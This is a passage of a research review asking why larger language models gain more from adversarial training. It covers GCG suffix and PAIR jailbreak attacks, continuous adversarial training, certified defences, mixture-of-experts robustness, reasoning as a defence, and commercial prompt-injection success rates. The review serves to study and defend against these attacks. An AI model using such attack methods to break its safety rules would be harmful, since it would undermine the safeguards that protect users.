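Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, avoid both obstacles by treating the model as a black box. Their method randomly deletes most of the words in a text, classifies thousands of such shortened copies and takes the most common answer. Suppose that it deletes each word with probability 0.9. If an attacker edits r words, all of them disappear from a copy with probability 0.9^r, and that copy's vote is unaffected. The edits can therefore lower the winner's share of the votes by at most 1 − 0.9^r and raise the runner-up's by the same amount. The answer is safe as long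 as the winner's lead is larger than

$$2\,(1 - 0.9^{r})$$

With a lead of 90 percentage points, this guarantees safety against five edited words. Even a unanimous vote guarantees no more than six. To cover ten words, roughly the length of a ten-token suffix, the method has to delete 95% of the words and still achieve a lead of about 80 points.

Huang and colleagues applied this to RoBERTa, a transformer, and accuracy fell much less than it did with the Lipschitz method. Because they estimated the vote shares from 4,000 random copies, each guarantee holds with 95% confidence.

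| Task | Accuracy without the method | Accuracy with it | Words deleted | Median guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 94.84% | 93.33% | 80% | 2 words |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 93.47% | 88.26% | 90% | 2 words |
| Spam (Spam-assassin) | 98.02% | 97.81% | 90% | 6 words |
| Satirical news (SatNews) | 94.22% | 92.07% | 95% | 8 words |

In spam detection, at least half of the emails received the highest guarantee possible at that deletion rate. Film reviews did much worse at the same rate, perhaps because their labels more often depend on a single word such as "not".

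Neither the parameter count nor the Lipschitz constant appears in this guarantee. A larger model would have a stronger guarantee only if its votes on heavily shortened texts were more one-sided.

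## Do theories built for transformers explain the size effect?

Training a model to behave well under small changes to a text's embeddings helps a great deal against adversarial suffixes. The differences between words and continuous inputs don't explain this result, because a suffix moves the text far outside the range of those small changes, where the training should do little.

Two theories analyse robustness in simplified transformers, but neither explains why larger models need fewer attacked examples. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) explains why training on perturbed embeddings can work, but the number of parameters does not appear in its result. *Bigger Is Safer* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) predicts that robustness grows with size, but it measures size by the dimension of an attention head, and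 its theory does not involve adversarial training.

### Training on perturbed embeddings

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, applied continuous adversarial training to chat models. Their training data contain harmful requests x, each with a safe reply s and a harmful reply h, as well as ordinary questions q with good answers a. The method, CAT, looks for the weights θ that achieve

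$$\min_\theta\; -\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(s \mid E(x)+\delta^*)}{p_\theta(h \mid E(x)+\delta^*)}\right] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(a \mid q)\big]$$

Here E(x) is the list of the request's embeddings, and δ* is the perturbation that makes the harmful reply most likely without moving any token's embedding by more than ε. The first term, weighted by α, trains the model to prefer the safe reply under attack. The second term keeps the model useful, because without it the model could learn to refuse everything.

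Finding δ* takes ten forward and ten backward passes through the model. An earlier method that trains on GCG suffixes needs 2,570 passes per attack, about 130 times as many.

Xhonneux and colleagues tested the trained models on 40 harmful requests, using GCG suffixes and PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request. The table gives the percentage of requests that got a harmful reply. These percentages include requests that a model would have answered even without an attack, so they can't be compared with those of Howe and colleagues.

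| Model | Parameters | GCG, before and after | PAIR, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 2 billion | 70 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 25 → 5 | 40 → 40 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 87.5 → 17.5 | 90 → 77.5 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 42.5 → 5 | 0 → 0 |

The perturbations are essential. When Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma and Phi-3-mini with a related method but left out the perturbations, GCG's success rate changed by at most 2.5 points, or one request in 40. They also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and under GCG, but their reported p-value implies that they computed it from only four models.

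These results can't show whether size matters, because the models come from different families and the two smaller ones were trained with a larger radius ε than the others.

Later methods reduced attack success rates further. MixAT (Dékány and colleagues, 2025) combines embedding perturbations with attacks made of real tokens. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, give more weight to the requests on which the model does worst. On Mistral, adding this weighting to CAT lowered the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 10.0% to 5.6%. On Zephyr, another 7-billion-parameter model, adding it to MixAT lowered the rate from 1.25% to zero, a difference of two successful attacks out of 160. The rate was also zero for one version of Llama 3, but that model answered only 65% of harmless requests. All four models in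 the study have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it doesn't test the effect of size either.

### Why small perturbations can protect against large ones

Fu and Wang's explanation uses a theory of in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. They study a transformer with a single self-attention layer that leaves out the usual exponential weighting.

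Each prompt contains N examples, where example i has an input x_i and an answer y_i = w · x_i. The vector w is different for every prompt, so the model must infer it from the examples to answer a new query. An embedding matrix W multiplies each input before the attention layer processes it. Adversarial training perturbs these embedded inputs by up to ε. At test time, the attacker instead perturbs the last M original inputs by up to ρ, which is how the theory models a suffix attack.

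The exact training problem is hard to solve, so Fu and Wang minimise an upper bound on the adversarial loss. In the simplest case, the inputs are single numbers with variance 1, the prompt is very long, and the embedding multiplies each input by σ. The trained model then answers with the correct value multiplied by

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\epsilon^2}$$

With σ = 1, training with ε = 1 halves the model's answers, and training with ε = 3 divides them by ten. Because the model responds linearly to changes in the example inputs, the effect of any attack on the examples, small or large, shrinks by the same factor. Training inside a small ball can therefore protect against attacks far outside it.

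Real transformers are not linear, so the argument may fail for them. The theory also takes vectors of real numbers as inputs, not tokens. Fu and Wang point out that one can represent a token as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and that an embedding table then works like the matrix W. Replacing one token with another would then always move the input by √2, so a radius ρ of √2 would cover every replacement. But the proof assumes Gaussian inputs, and these vectors are not Gaussian.

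### What the bound depends on

For the general case, Fu and Wang prove that the expected error under attack is at most about

$$\frac{\left(1+M\rho^2/N^2\right)\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4} \;+\; \text{constant}$$

where d is the width of the embedding. The σ_i are the singular values of W, which measure how much it stretches its inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest of them. A larger training radius ε lowers the bound, as the simple case suggests.

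The proof seems to be missing a factor of M. The attack changes a sum of M terms, so its squared effect should grow with M² rather than M. Correcting this would change how the bound depends on suffix length, but not how it depends on the model.

The constant in the bound is a more serious weakness. It equals the variance of the correct answers, which is twice the expected error of a model that always answers zero. The bound therefore never guarantees that the trained model does better than one that ignores its prompt. In the simple case, the error without an attack is 0.125 at ε = 1 and 0.405 at ε = 3, compared with 0.5 for always answering zero. So part of what the bound counts as robustness comes from the model responding less to its prompt, much as a chat model can become safe by refusing everything.

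The bound does not include the number of parameters. It does not include the attention weights either, because the trained model's predictions depend only on the embedding matrix. It does depend on width, since the sum has d terms. If the singular values stay the same, the first part of the bound grows in proportion to width, so it would be ten times as large for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model as for the 70-million one. Taken literally, the guarantee gets weaker as models grow, but that doesn't mean larger models are less robust.

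Size could still have an indirect effect through the singular values, because the bound is lower when they are similar. For example, two embedding matrices can have the same overall size when one has singular values of 1 and 1 and the other has 1.4 and 0.2. With ε = 0.5 and no attack, the first part of the bound is 1.9 for the matrix with equal values and 60 for the other. If the singular values were more similar in larger models, the theory would give those models a lower bound. Computing the singular values for every Pythia model would test this.

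Fu and Wang's analysis builds on a 2025 result by Fu and colleagues about suffix length. As Zhang, Birrell and colleagues summarise it, training on suffixes of a given length protects against suffixes that are quadratically longer. If the constants were 1, training on ten-token suffixes would protect against suffixes of about 100 tokens. This helps explain why short attacks that take little compute can be enough for training, but the result compares suffixes of different lengths, not models of different sizes.

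### Testing the role of the embedding matrix

To test their theory, Fu and Wang added to CAT a penalty that makes the singular values of the embedding matrix more equal. They trained six models and attacked each with 100 harmful requests, five times per request. To measure usefulness, they had a larger model compare each model's answers with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The table gives the success rate of GCG and the percentage of comparisons that each model won.

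| Model | GCG: original | CAT | CAT with penalty | Wins: original | CAT | CAT with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6 | 12.6 | 16.4 | 76.9 | 36.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 91.0 | 15.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0 | 23.6 | 15.6 | 86.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 86.0 | 45.7 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2 | 20.6 | 16.8 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 74.1 |
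| Gemma 2B | 41.8 | 18.0 | 16.0 | 64.0 | 41.8 | 40.4 |

The penalty made Vicuna and Mistral much more useful but slightly less robust. It made Llama 2 more robust but slightly less useful, and it made Llama 3.1 much less useful.

But Fu and Wang also lowered α, the weight of the adversarial loss, from 0.5 in ordinary CAT to 0.1 in the version with the penalty. That change could by itself explain why Vicuna and Mistral stayed more useful. Varying the strength of the penalty between 0.2 and 1.0 produced no consistent trend, which Fu and Wang attribute to the optimizer. Without a run at α = 0.1 and no penalty to separate the two changes, the experiment is weak evidence that the singular values matter.

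It provides even less evidence about the effect of size. After CAT, GCG succeeded 18.0% of the time against the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, within the 3.4% to 23.6% range for the five larger models.

### Robustness and the attention head dimension

Each self-attention layer in a transformer has several heads. Each head compares tokens using vectors whose length, m, is called the head dimension. Zhang, Zhang and Liu use m to measure a model's capacity.

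They also study a one-layer linear transformer that infers a vector of weights from N examples in its prompt. The attacker changes the distribution from which the tasks come and leaves the individual prompts alone. If the weight vectors usually centre on zero, for example, the attacker might centre them on a point at distance ρ. The expected error is then at most about

$$\text{error without the shift} \;+\; C_1\,\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} \;+\; C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt N}$$

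where d is the dimension of the inputs and C₁ and C₂ are constants. If the middle term is the main one, a model with four times the head dimension tolerates a shift twice as large for the same increase in error. From this, Zhang, Zhang and Liu conclude that the tolerable shift grows in proportion to √m.

That growth can't continue forever, because the last term doesn't depend on m. Suppose that d and N are both 20, C₁ is √2, C₂ is 1/2, and the error may rise by 1. Raising m from 4 to 64 then increases the tolerable shift 3.5-fold, close to the fourfold increase expected from √m growth. Raising m from 64 to 1,024 only doubles the shift, which can't exceed 3 for any m.

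The derivation also assumes the effect of size it is meant to explain. Zhang, Zhang and Liu first show that the trained model's predictions match those of ridge regression, a standard statistical method with no attention heads. Their bound on its sensitivity does not contain m. The factor √(d/m) enters only later, as a "scaling assumption" about models with several heads. They checked their derivations with the proof assistant Lean, which can confirm that the conclusions follow from the assumptions but not that the assumptions describe real models.

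In experiments on synthetic data, with m from 4 to 1,024, the tolerable shift grew as m to the power 0.453, close to the predicted 0.5. At that rate, a 256-fold increase in m raises the tolerable shift about 12-fold instead of the predicted 16-fold.

Adversarial training appears only as an alternative to increasing m, which reduced the error under attack more in one synthetic comparison. This concerns whether size can replace adversarial training, not whether size makes it work better. In language models, by contrast, Howe and colleagues found that a small model with adversarial training was more robust than a large one without it.

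### Flipped labels in real models

Zhang, Zhang and Liu also tested 21 language models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters. Each model received four or eight examples labelled "safe" or "unsafe" and then had to label a new one. The attack flipped the labels of some examples. A model's safe radius was the largest share of flipped labels at which at least 70% of its answers were still correct.

Among the Qwen2.5 models, the safe radius with four examples was 0.37 at 0.5 billion parameters, 0.40 at 1.5 billion and 0.60 at 3 billion. For these three models, Zhang, Zhang and Liu report that the radius grew as parameter count to the power 0.276, with an R² of 0.999. The radii in their table give a power of about 0.25 and a much looser fit, with an R² of 0.77.

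In three families, a larger model did worse than a smaller one with the same head dimension.

| Family | Smaller model | Safe radius | Larger model | Safe radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 0.60 | 7 billion | 0.57 |
| Cerebras-GPT | 590 million | 0.30 | 1.3 billion | 0.20 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 0.31 | 6.9 billion | 0.22 |

All six models have a head dimension of 128, so the formula predicts equal performance within each pair, while an explanation based on parameter count predicts that the larger model does better. To explain the Qwen2.5 result, Zhang, Zhang and Liu suggest multiplying the head dimension by the number of layers, because the 3-billion-parameter model has 36 layers and the 7-billion-parameter model has 28. That doesn't work for the other two pairs, where the larger model has more layers.

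The safe radius is a doubtful measure of robustness. When 60% of the labels are wrong, a model that learns from the examples should get most answers wrong. A model that gets 70% right must be relying on what it learned about the words "safe" and "unsafe" before it saw the examples. A model can therefore score better by ignoring its examples, although the theory is about models that learn from them.

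The safe radius also depends heavily on accuracy before the attack. A model that starts below 70% gets a radius of about zero, even if the attack barely affects it. This accounts for part of the 0.90 correlation that Zhang, Zhang and Liu found between accuracy and safe radius. It may also explain the Pythia result, because the 6.9-billion-parameter model started at 71% and the 1.4-billion-parameter model at 96%.

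### Pythia's head dimensions

The Pythia family is better for separating head dimension from parameter count, because the two do not rise together. The table uses the configurations that Biderman and colleagues published. The last column applies the √m rule, with the 70-million-parameter model set to 1.

| Parameters | Width | Heads | Head dimension | Head dimension × layers | Predicted tolerable shift |
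|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 512 | 8 | 64 | 384 | 1.0 |
| 160 million | 768 | 12 | 64 | 768 | 1.0 |
| 410 million | 1,024 | 16 | 64 | 1,536 | 1.0 |
| 1 billion | 2,048 | 8 | 256 | 4,096 | 2.0 |
| 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 16 | 128 | 3,072 | 1.4 |
| 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 32 | 80 | 2,560 | 1.1 |
| 6.9 billion | 4,096 | 32 | 128 | 4,096 | 1.4 |
| 12 billion | 5,120 | 40 | 128 | 4,608 | 1.4 |

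According to the √m rule, the 1-billion model should be the most robust, and the 2.8-billion model should be barely more robust than the smallest. Multiplying by the number of layers moves the 12-billion model to the top, but the 1-billion model still ranks above the 2.8-billion one.

Howe and colleagues' 2024 experiment could not distinguish the two accounts, because its largest model had 1 billion parameters and head dimension never falls as the models grow to that size. The larger models in their 2025 experiment allow a better test, although a suffix attack is not a shift in the distribution of tasks. The most informative comparison is between the 1-billion and 2.8-billion models. The 1-billion model should be more robust if head dimension matters most, and the 2.8-billion model should be if parameter count does.

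## What else grows with parameter count, and can its effect be separated?

Larger language models are also pretrained with more computation, learn new tasks from fewer examples and often start out more robust. They have more layers or wider ones, and they do more computation on every input. Any of these differences could make adversarial training work better even if parameter count itself had no effect. Most experiments that hold one of these differences fixed use images. The experiment closest to a direct test added parameters to image models while keeping computation almost constant, and it found a benefit that soon levelled off.

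### Pretraining computation and skill

In Pythia, pretraining computation rises in proportion to parameter count. The extra computation may give a larger model better features (internal signals that track what a text is about). A spam filter with good features can classify an email by what it offers, while a weaker filter relies more on individual words, which an attacker can easily add in a suffix. If better features explain the benefit of size, a small model pretrained long enough to match a larger model's skill should gain as much from adversarial training.

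Qwen2.5 partly separates size from pretraining computation. By the token counts that Howe and colleagues estimate, the smallest Qwen2.5 model received about 6 × 0.5 billion × 18 trillion = 5.4 × 10^22 operations. That is 2.6 times as much as the largest Pythia model, which has 23 times as many parameters. Before an attack, the two are about equally good at most tasks:

| Task | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Pythia, 11.6 billion |
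|---|---|---|
| Spam | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Film reviews | 95.0% | 95.5% |
| Helpful | 67.0% | 60.9% |
| Harmless | 66.8% | 68.8% |

If parameter count determines how much a model benefits from adversarial training, the small Qwen2.5 model should benefit as much as a Pythia model with half a billion parameters. If skill or pretraining computation determines it, the small Qwen2.5 model should benefit as much as the largest Pythia. Howe and colleagues plotted the two families separately, but the same training runs would allow this comparison. The comparison would be rough because the families also differ in vocabulary and training data.

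Howe and colleagues tentatively tie the smaller differences between Qwen2.5 sizes to training data generated by larger models. This also fits an explanation based on skill, because a small model that learns from a larger model's text may pick up some of its skill. On film reviews, accuracy rises by 1.5 points between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, compared with 9.4 points in Pythia. But the Pythia models span a factor of 1,500 in size, compared with 28 for Qwen2.5. A fairer comparison would use only the Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, which span a factor of 29.

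More pretraining computation does not reliably make models more robust without adversarial training. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Ren and colleagues in which robustness to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) fell as pretraining computation rose. So if pretraining explains the size effect, it probably does so by making models better at learning from adversarial examples.

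### Differences between checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during pretraining. In Howe and colleagues' 2024 experiments, switching to a neighbouring checkpoint sometimes changed robustness more than a tenfold difference in size did. Neighbouring checkpoints have the same number of parameters and almost the same amount of pretraining, so neither factor can explain such differences.

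This makes comparisons between two sizes unreliable. Repeating the fine-tuning with several random seeds doesn't solve the problem, because every run for a given size starts from the same pretrained weights. If the 410-million-parameter model is unusually fragile after pretraining by chance, it will look fragile with every seed. A trend across ten sizes is more reliable because these chance differences partly cancel out.

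Suppose the attack success rate varies between checkpoints of the same size with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With three checkpoints at each of two sizes, the difference in mean success rate between the sizes has a standard error of 15 × √(2/3), or about 12 points. Reducing that error to 5 points would take 18 checkpoints per size.

### Learning any task from fewer examples

Larger language models generally need fewer examples to learn a new task, and resisting adversarial suffixes may be one more such task. If the parameter-count account is right, at least in the form based on smoothness, extra parameters help with robustness in particular. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could teach the same models a control task unrelated to attacks, such as deciding whether an email's second sentence is longer than its first. If the larger model needs a quarter as many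 examples as the smaller one for both tasks, its advantage in adversarial training comes only from learning faster in general.

Howe and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 models were steadily more robust on StrongREJECT, which tests whether chat models refuse harmful requests. The pattern was much less clear for classifiers without adversarial training. Their suggested explanation for the StrongREJECT results is that all the chat models had been through safety training, and the larger ones had learned more from it.

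Differences in ability could also explain the pattern. Before the attack, the smallest chat model refused 55.6% of the harmful requests, compared with 98.1% for the largest. A model that refuses little more than half probably refuses many of them by a narrow margin, which an attack can easily overturn.

### A head start in robustness

If larger models are more robust before adversarial training begins, they will reach any robustness target sooner, even if all models improve at the same rate. To test whether larger models also learn faster, researchers can check whether the smaller model's delay in reaching the target grows as the target becomes stricter.

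Suppose a small model is fooled 90% of the time at first, and each round of training halves its odds of being fooled. The table compares it with two large models. One starts at 53% and its odds also halve each round, while the other starts at 90% and its odds fall by a factor of four each round.

| | Rounds to reach 20% | Small model's delay | Rounds to reach 5% | Small model's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
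| Small model | 5.2 | – | 7.4 | – |
| Large model with a head start | 2.2 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Large model that learns faster | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

If larger models only have a head start, smaller models should trail them by a constant delay, but the delay should grow if larger models learn faster. The 2025 results look more like a head start, since models of all sizes improved at comparable rates when Howe and colleagues measured adversarial training relative to pretraining.

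Larger models may be harder to attack even before adversarial training. An initial attack success rate near 100%, as in one of the 2024 experiments, can hide this difference, but the number of search steps an attacker needs can reveal it. In the final version of their paper, Howe and colleagues report that, without adversarial training, attackers needed more steps to reach the same success rate against larger Pythia models than against smaller ones, with some exceptions in the spam results. Against Qwen2.5 models, attackers needed similar numbers of steps across sizes.

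After adversarial training, model size also made less difference in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia, at least against 128-step attacks. The head-start explanation predicts this, but two model families are too few to establish the pattern.

### Depth and width

Extra layers give a model more successive steps to process a text, and extra width gives it more numbers to represent each token. Both can make image models more robust. Adding parameters to an ordinary network means adding layers or width, so researchers can't completely separate the effect of parameter count from the effects of depth and width. They can still check whether the benefit depends on the total number of parameters or on just depth or just width.

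Three Pythia models are well suited to separating the effects of width and depth. The 410-million and 1.4-billion-parameter models both have 24 layers, but their widths are 1,024 and 2,048. The 1-billion-parameter model has the same width as the 1.4-billion one but only 16 layers.

| If the benefit depends mainly on | Expected order, from least to most benefit |
|---|---|
| Parameter count | 410 million, 1 billion, 1.4 billion |
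| Depth | 1 billion, then the other two about equal |
| Width | 410 million, then the other two about equal |

The 1-billion-parameter model also has an unusually large head dimension, which could be the cause of a good result. A poor result would be more informative. If the model gained less than the 410-million-parameter model despite having more parameters, width and pretraining computation, the most likely explanation would be its depth. But with only one pretraining run per size, chance could easily change which model gains more.

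### More parameters at nearly the same computation

In an ordinary network, every parameter is used to process every input, so a larger model also does more computation. A mixture-of-experts model instead contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each piece of the input to only a few of them. Adding experts therefore increases the parameter count but hardly changes the amount of computation.

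Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, used mixture-of-experts models to study whether adding parameters improves robustness when computation stays about the same. Their theory covers linear experts with fixed routing. Suppose the two training inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the correct output for both is 1. A single linear model needs the weights (1, 1), which give it a Lipschitz constant of √2. If each input has its own expert, the experts can use the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with a Lipschitz constant of 1.

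The same argument works for E experts if each receives data from its own subspace and all the subspaces are perpendicular. The single model's weight vector w is then the sum of the experts' weight vectors w₁ to w_E. These are perpendicular too, so by Pythagoras

$$\|w\|^2 = \|w_1\|^2 + \dots + \|w_E\|^2$$

If all the experts' vectors have the same length, each expert's Lipschitz constant is smaller than the single model's by a factor of √E, where E is the number of experts (5.7 for 32 experts). The minimum Lipschitz constant under the law of robustness falls by the same factor when the parameter count grows E-fold, so in this special case the mixture makes full use of its extra parameters.

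The advantage can disappear when experts receive similar data. Suppose the inputs are 1 and −1, and the correct output for both is again 1. A linear model without a constant term does best by answering 0 everywhere, which makes it perfectly smooth. Separate experts, one for each input, need slopes of 1 and −1 to fit the data, so the single model is smoother only because it fails to fit them.

A router that responds to the input adds another source of steepness. If the model blends two experts with outputs f₁ and f₂, the slope due to the router at the point where both have equal weight is

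$$\tfrac14\,|f_1-f_2|\cdot\|s_1-s_2\|$$

where s₁ and s₂ are the vectors that the router uses to score the experts. If the outputs are 1 and −1 and the router's vectors are 20 apart, this slope is 10, however smooth the experts are. Practical models switch abruptly between experts instead of blending them all, so their outputs can jump and they need not have a finite Lipschitz constant at all.

### Results for mixture-of-experts image models

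Puigcerver and colleagues compared an ordinary vision transformer with versions that had a set of 2 to 32 experts in place of every second feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately. A router chose two experts for each image patch. The researchers pretrained all the models on about 300 million images, then fine-tuned them on ImageNet.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Operations per image (billions) | Error on ordinary ImageNet images |
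|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 102 | 8.9 | 19.3% |
| 2 experts | 131 | 12.1 | 18.9% |
| 4 experts | 187 | 12.2 | 18.7% |
| 8 experts | 301 | 12.2 | 18.0% |
| 16 experts | 527 | 12.3 | 17.8% |
| 32 experts | 981 | 12.4 | 17.8% |
| Larger ordinary model | 194 | 17.9 | 17.2% |

The model with 32 experts made fewer errors than the basic ordinary model over a wide range of attack strengths. But it used 39% more computation per image, so the comparison does not quite hold computation fixed.

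The comparison among the mixtures isolates parameter count better, because going from 2 to 32 experts multiplies the parameter count by 7.5 but increases computation by only 2.5%. On the pretraining task, resistance to attack improved up to 16 experts, and the curves for 16 and 32 largely overlapped. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, all the models with more than two experts did about equally well under attack, although their parameter counts ranged from 187 million to 981 million.

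The larger ordinary model roughly matched the 32-expert model under attack with a fifth as many parameters, which is evidence against an explanation based on parameter count alone. But it used 44% more computation per image. It also had 18 layers instead of 12 and was somewhat wider, which may have contributed.

In the part of the study that involved adversarial training, Puigcerver and colleagues fine-tuned the basic ordinary model and the 32-expert model on images that an attacker had altered by up to about 3% of the colour range. The 32-expert model again did better across a wide range of attack strengths. On unaltered images, its error rate was 49.8%, compared with 51.7% for the ordinary model.

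That lead need not come from greater robustness. The study measures total error under attack, which includes images that a model gets wrong even without an attack. If an attack flipped 40% of each model's correct answers, the ordinary model's error would rise to 71.0% and the 32-expert model's to 69.9%. The mixture would appear about one point better even though the attack success rate was the same for both models.

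The experiment can't show whether more parameters make adversarial training work better, because it includes only two adversarially trained models. Puigcerver and colleagues also don't report error bars, though they say accuracy under attack was fairly stable across settings.

The experts may also have been largely redundant. A stronger attack changed up to about half of the router's choices in one layer, but the model kept its advantage. This suggests that experts often give similar outputs near the points where the router switches between them. If 32 experts have learned only a few distinct functions, the parameter count overstates how much the model can represent.

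### More computation with the same parameters

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, so a developer can run the opposite test by increasing the computation per input while leaving every weight unchanged. Zaremba and colleagues did this with two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without adversarial training for the tasks in the study.

In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus 1, or seven times the correct answer. Some attacks used many misleading examples. In others, a second language model made as many as 25 attempts, using earlier failures to improve later ones. Attack success often fell towards zero as the model under attack did more reasoning.

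The benefit of more reasoning was much less reliable when the rules were ambiguous. For harmful requests, attackers often found a wording that did not clearly break the rules, and more reasoning didn't help. Reasoning also did little against altered images. Attacks on images succeeded 46% of the time at first and 39% at the highest level of reasoning (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025, *Get RICH or Die Scaling*).

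In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. When they raised the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of malicious instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%, but the models' responses to harmful requests hardly changed. The longer limit allows 160 times as much computation, counting only the text that a model writes. An ordinary model would need about 5 trillion parameters to use that much computation on 100 tokens.

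However, longer reasoning can do harm if attackers can read it and exploit what it contains. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the share of cases in which the reasoning contained nothing malicious fell from about 90% to below 20%. Length can be dangerous because each additional token is another chance to reveal a secret. If that chance is an independent 0.01% per token, the probability of revealing the secret is 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000.

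These studies show that more computation can improve robustness at a fixed parameter count, but not that it explains the size effect in Howe and colleagues' classifiers, which answer in a single pass without writing out reasoning. A larger model does more computation within each pass, which may not help in the same way.

### How adversarial training interacts with computation

McDonald and colleagues tested whether extra computation helps more after adversarial training. They compared three versions of LLaVA-v1.5, a model that reads both images and text. One had no adversarial training, one had a vision component with light adversarial training, and one had adversarial training throughout. They measured each version's accuracy on 200 attacked images, both when it answered immediately and when it wrote out its reasoning first.

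| Adversarial training | Immediate answer | With reasoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 44.5% | 6.5 points |
| Light | 56.0% | 65.5% | 9.5 points |
| Extensive | 62.0% | 73.0% | 11.0 points |

Without adversarial training, the gain was not statistically significant at the 1% level McDonald and colleagues chose. Their explanation is that a model can resist an attack by reasoning only if it still perceives the attacked image well enough to follow its instructions.

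A larger size did not substitute for adversarial training. When the models reasoned before answering, accuracy on the attacked images rose from 27.0% to 27.5% for Llama-3.2-Vision, which has 90 billion parameters, and from 13.0% to 18.0% for Qwen-2.5-VL, which has 72 billion. These models chose among 1,000 labels and the LLaVA models among 30, so their accuracies aren't comparable and their gains are only roughly comparable.

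In another experiment, McDonald and colleagues added computation by repeating a sentence that contradicted the attacker's goal. Five repetitions raised the number of search steps the attacker needed to fool the model with extensive adversarial training from 25 to 63. For the model without adversarial training, the number rose only from 6 to 7. Repeating a sentence also emphasises its content, so the added computation may not be the only cause of the increase.

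If the extra computation inside a larger model works like extra reasoning, adversarial training would be more useful in larger models even if parameter count itself did not matter. In that case, adversarial training should help an ordinary model more if each layer is applied twice, which adds computation but no parameters. It should not help a mixture-of-experts model more if the model has more experts but uses the same number for each token, because only the parameter count grows.

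### Larger and smaller commercial models

Companies' safety reports include some comparisons of larger and smaller models, but little evidence about the effect of parameter count. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's report on its Mythos Preview model, reports a test by the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A single attempt to insert malicious instructions succeeded about 18% of the time against Opus 4.6, about 14% against Sonnet 4.6 (from Anthropic's smaller tier), and 0.1% against Mythos Preview.

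The smaller tier therefore did slightly better than the larger one within the same generation, and a newer model did far better than both. Anthropic also reports that Sonnet 5 resists such attacks better than Sonnet 4.6, an earlier model in the same tier.

In OpenAI's *GPT 5 6 August Updates*, GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna score almost the same on difficult prompts about violent crime (0.959 and 0.957) and nonviolent crime (0.997 and 0.990). These tests measure whether a model's answers follow the rules, not how well it resists optimised attacks.

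We can't attribute any of these differences to size without knowing the parameter counts and the details of the adversarial training. A company may also give its larger models more safety training, or use a larger model to train a smaller one.

### Shrinking a model after training

Comparing models trained at different sizes can't show whether a robust model needs its parameters to represent its final behaviour or only to learn it. One way to find out is to train a large model adversarially, shrink it, and attack it again.

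**Pruning** removes weights that have little effect. Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters keeps its robustness after losing 90% of them, while a model that starts training with 100 million never reaches the same level. Then 100 million parameters are enough to represent the robust behaviour, and the larger model's advantage is that training can find it. The law of robustness is about how many parameters a model needs to represent a robust function, so it would not explain that advantage.

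**Quantisation** stores each weight with fewer bits. It reduces the number of different functions the model can compute, which the law's proof depends on, without changing depth, width or the number of weights. Going from 32 bits to 4 reduces the number of possible functions as much as removing seven-eighths of the parameters would, and raises the law's minimum Lipschitz constant by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. A fall in robustness only on noisy tasks where the model had memorised wrong labels would support the law, but rounding errors would be a simpler explanation for an equal fall on all tasks.

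**Distillation** trains a small model to imitate a large one, called the teacher. If the small model became as robust as its teacher this way but not when trained directly, a lack of parameters could not explain why direct training failed. The teacher's answers contain more information than the original labels, so a fair comparison would need a second small model trained on another small model's answers.

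Rounding weights or activations can make a model look robust when it is not, because it can disrupt the gradients that GCG uses to choose tokens. The attack may then fail even though damaging suffixes exist. A researcher should also use BEAST, which needs no gradients, and try suffixes built against the original model.

### An experiment to isolate parameter count

The main comparison needs two models with equal depth and equal skill but different widths. Pythia's 410-million and 1.4-billion models are good candidates because both have 24 layers and 16 heads. Biderman and colleagues saved checkpoints throughout pretraining, about one for every 2 billion tokens, so a researcher could choose two earlier versions of the larger model:

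- **Equal skill:** the checkpoint at which the larger model predicts unseen text as well as the finished smaller one.
- **Equal pretraining computation:** the checkpoint after about 88 billion tokens, since 1.4 billion × 88 billion is about the same as 410 million × 300 billion.

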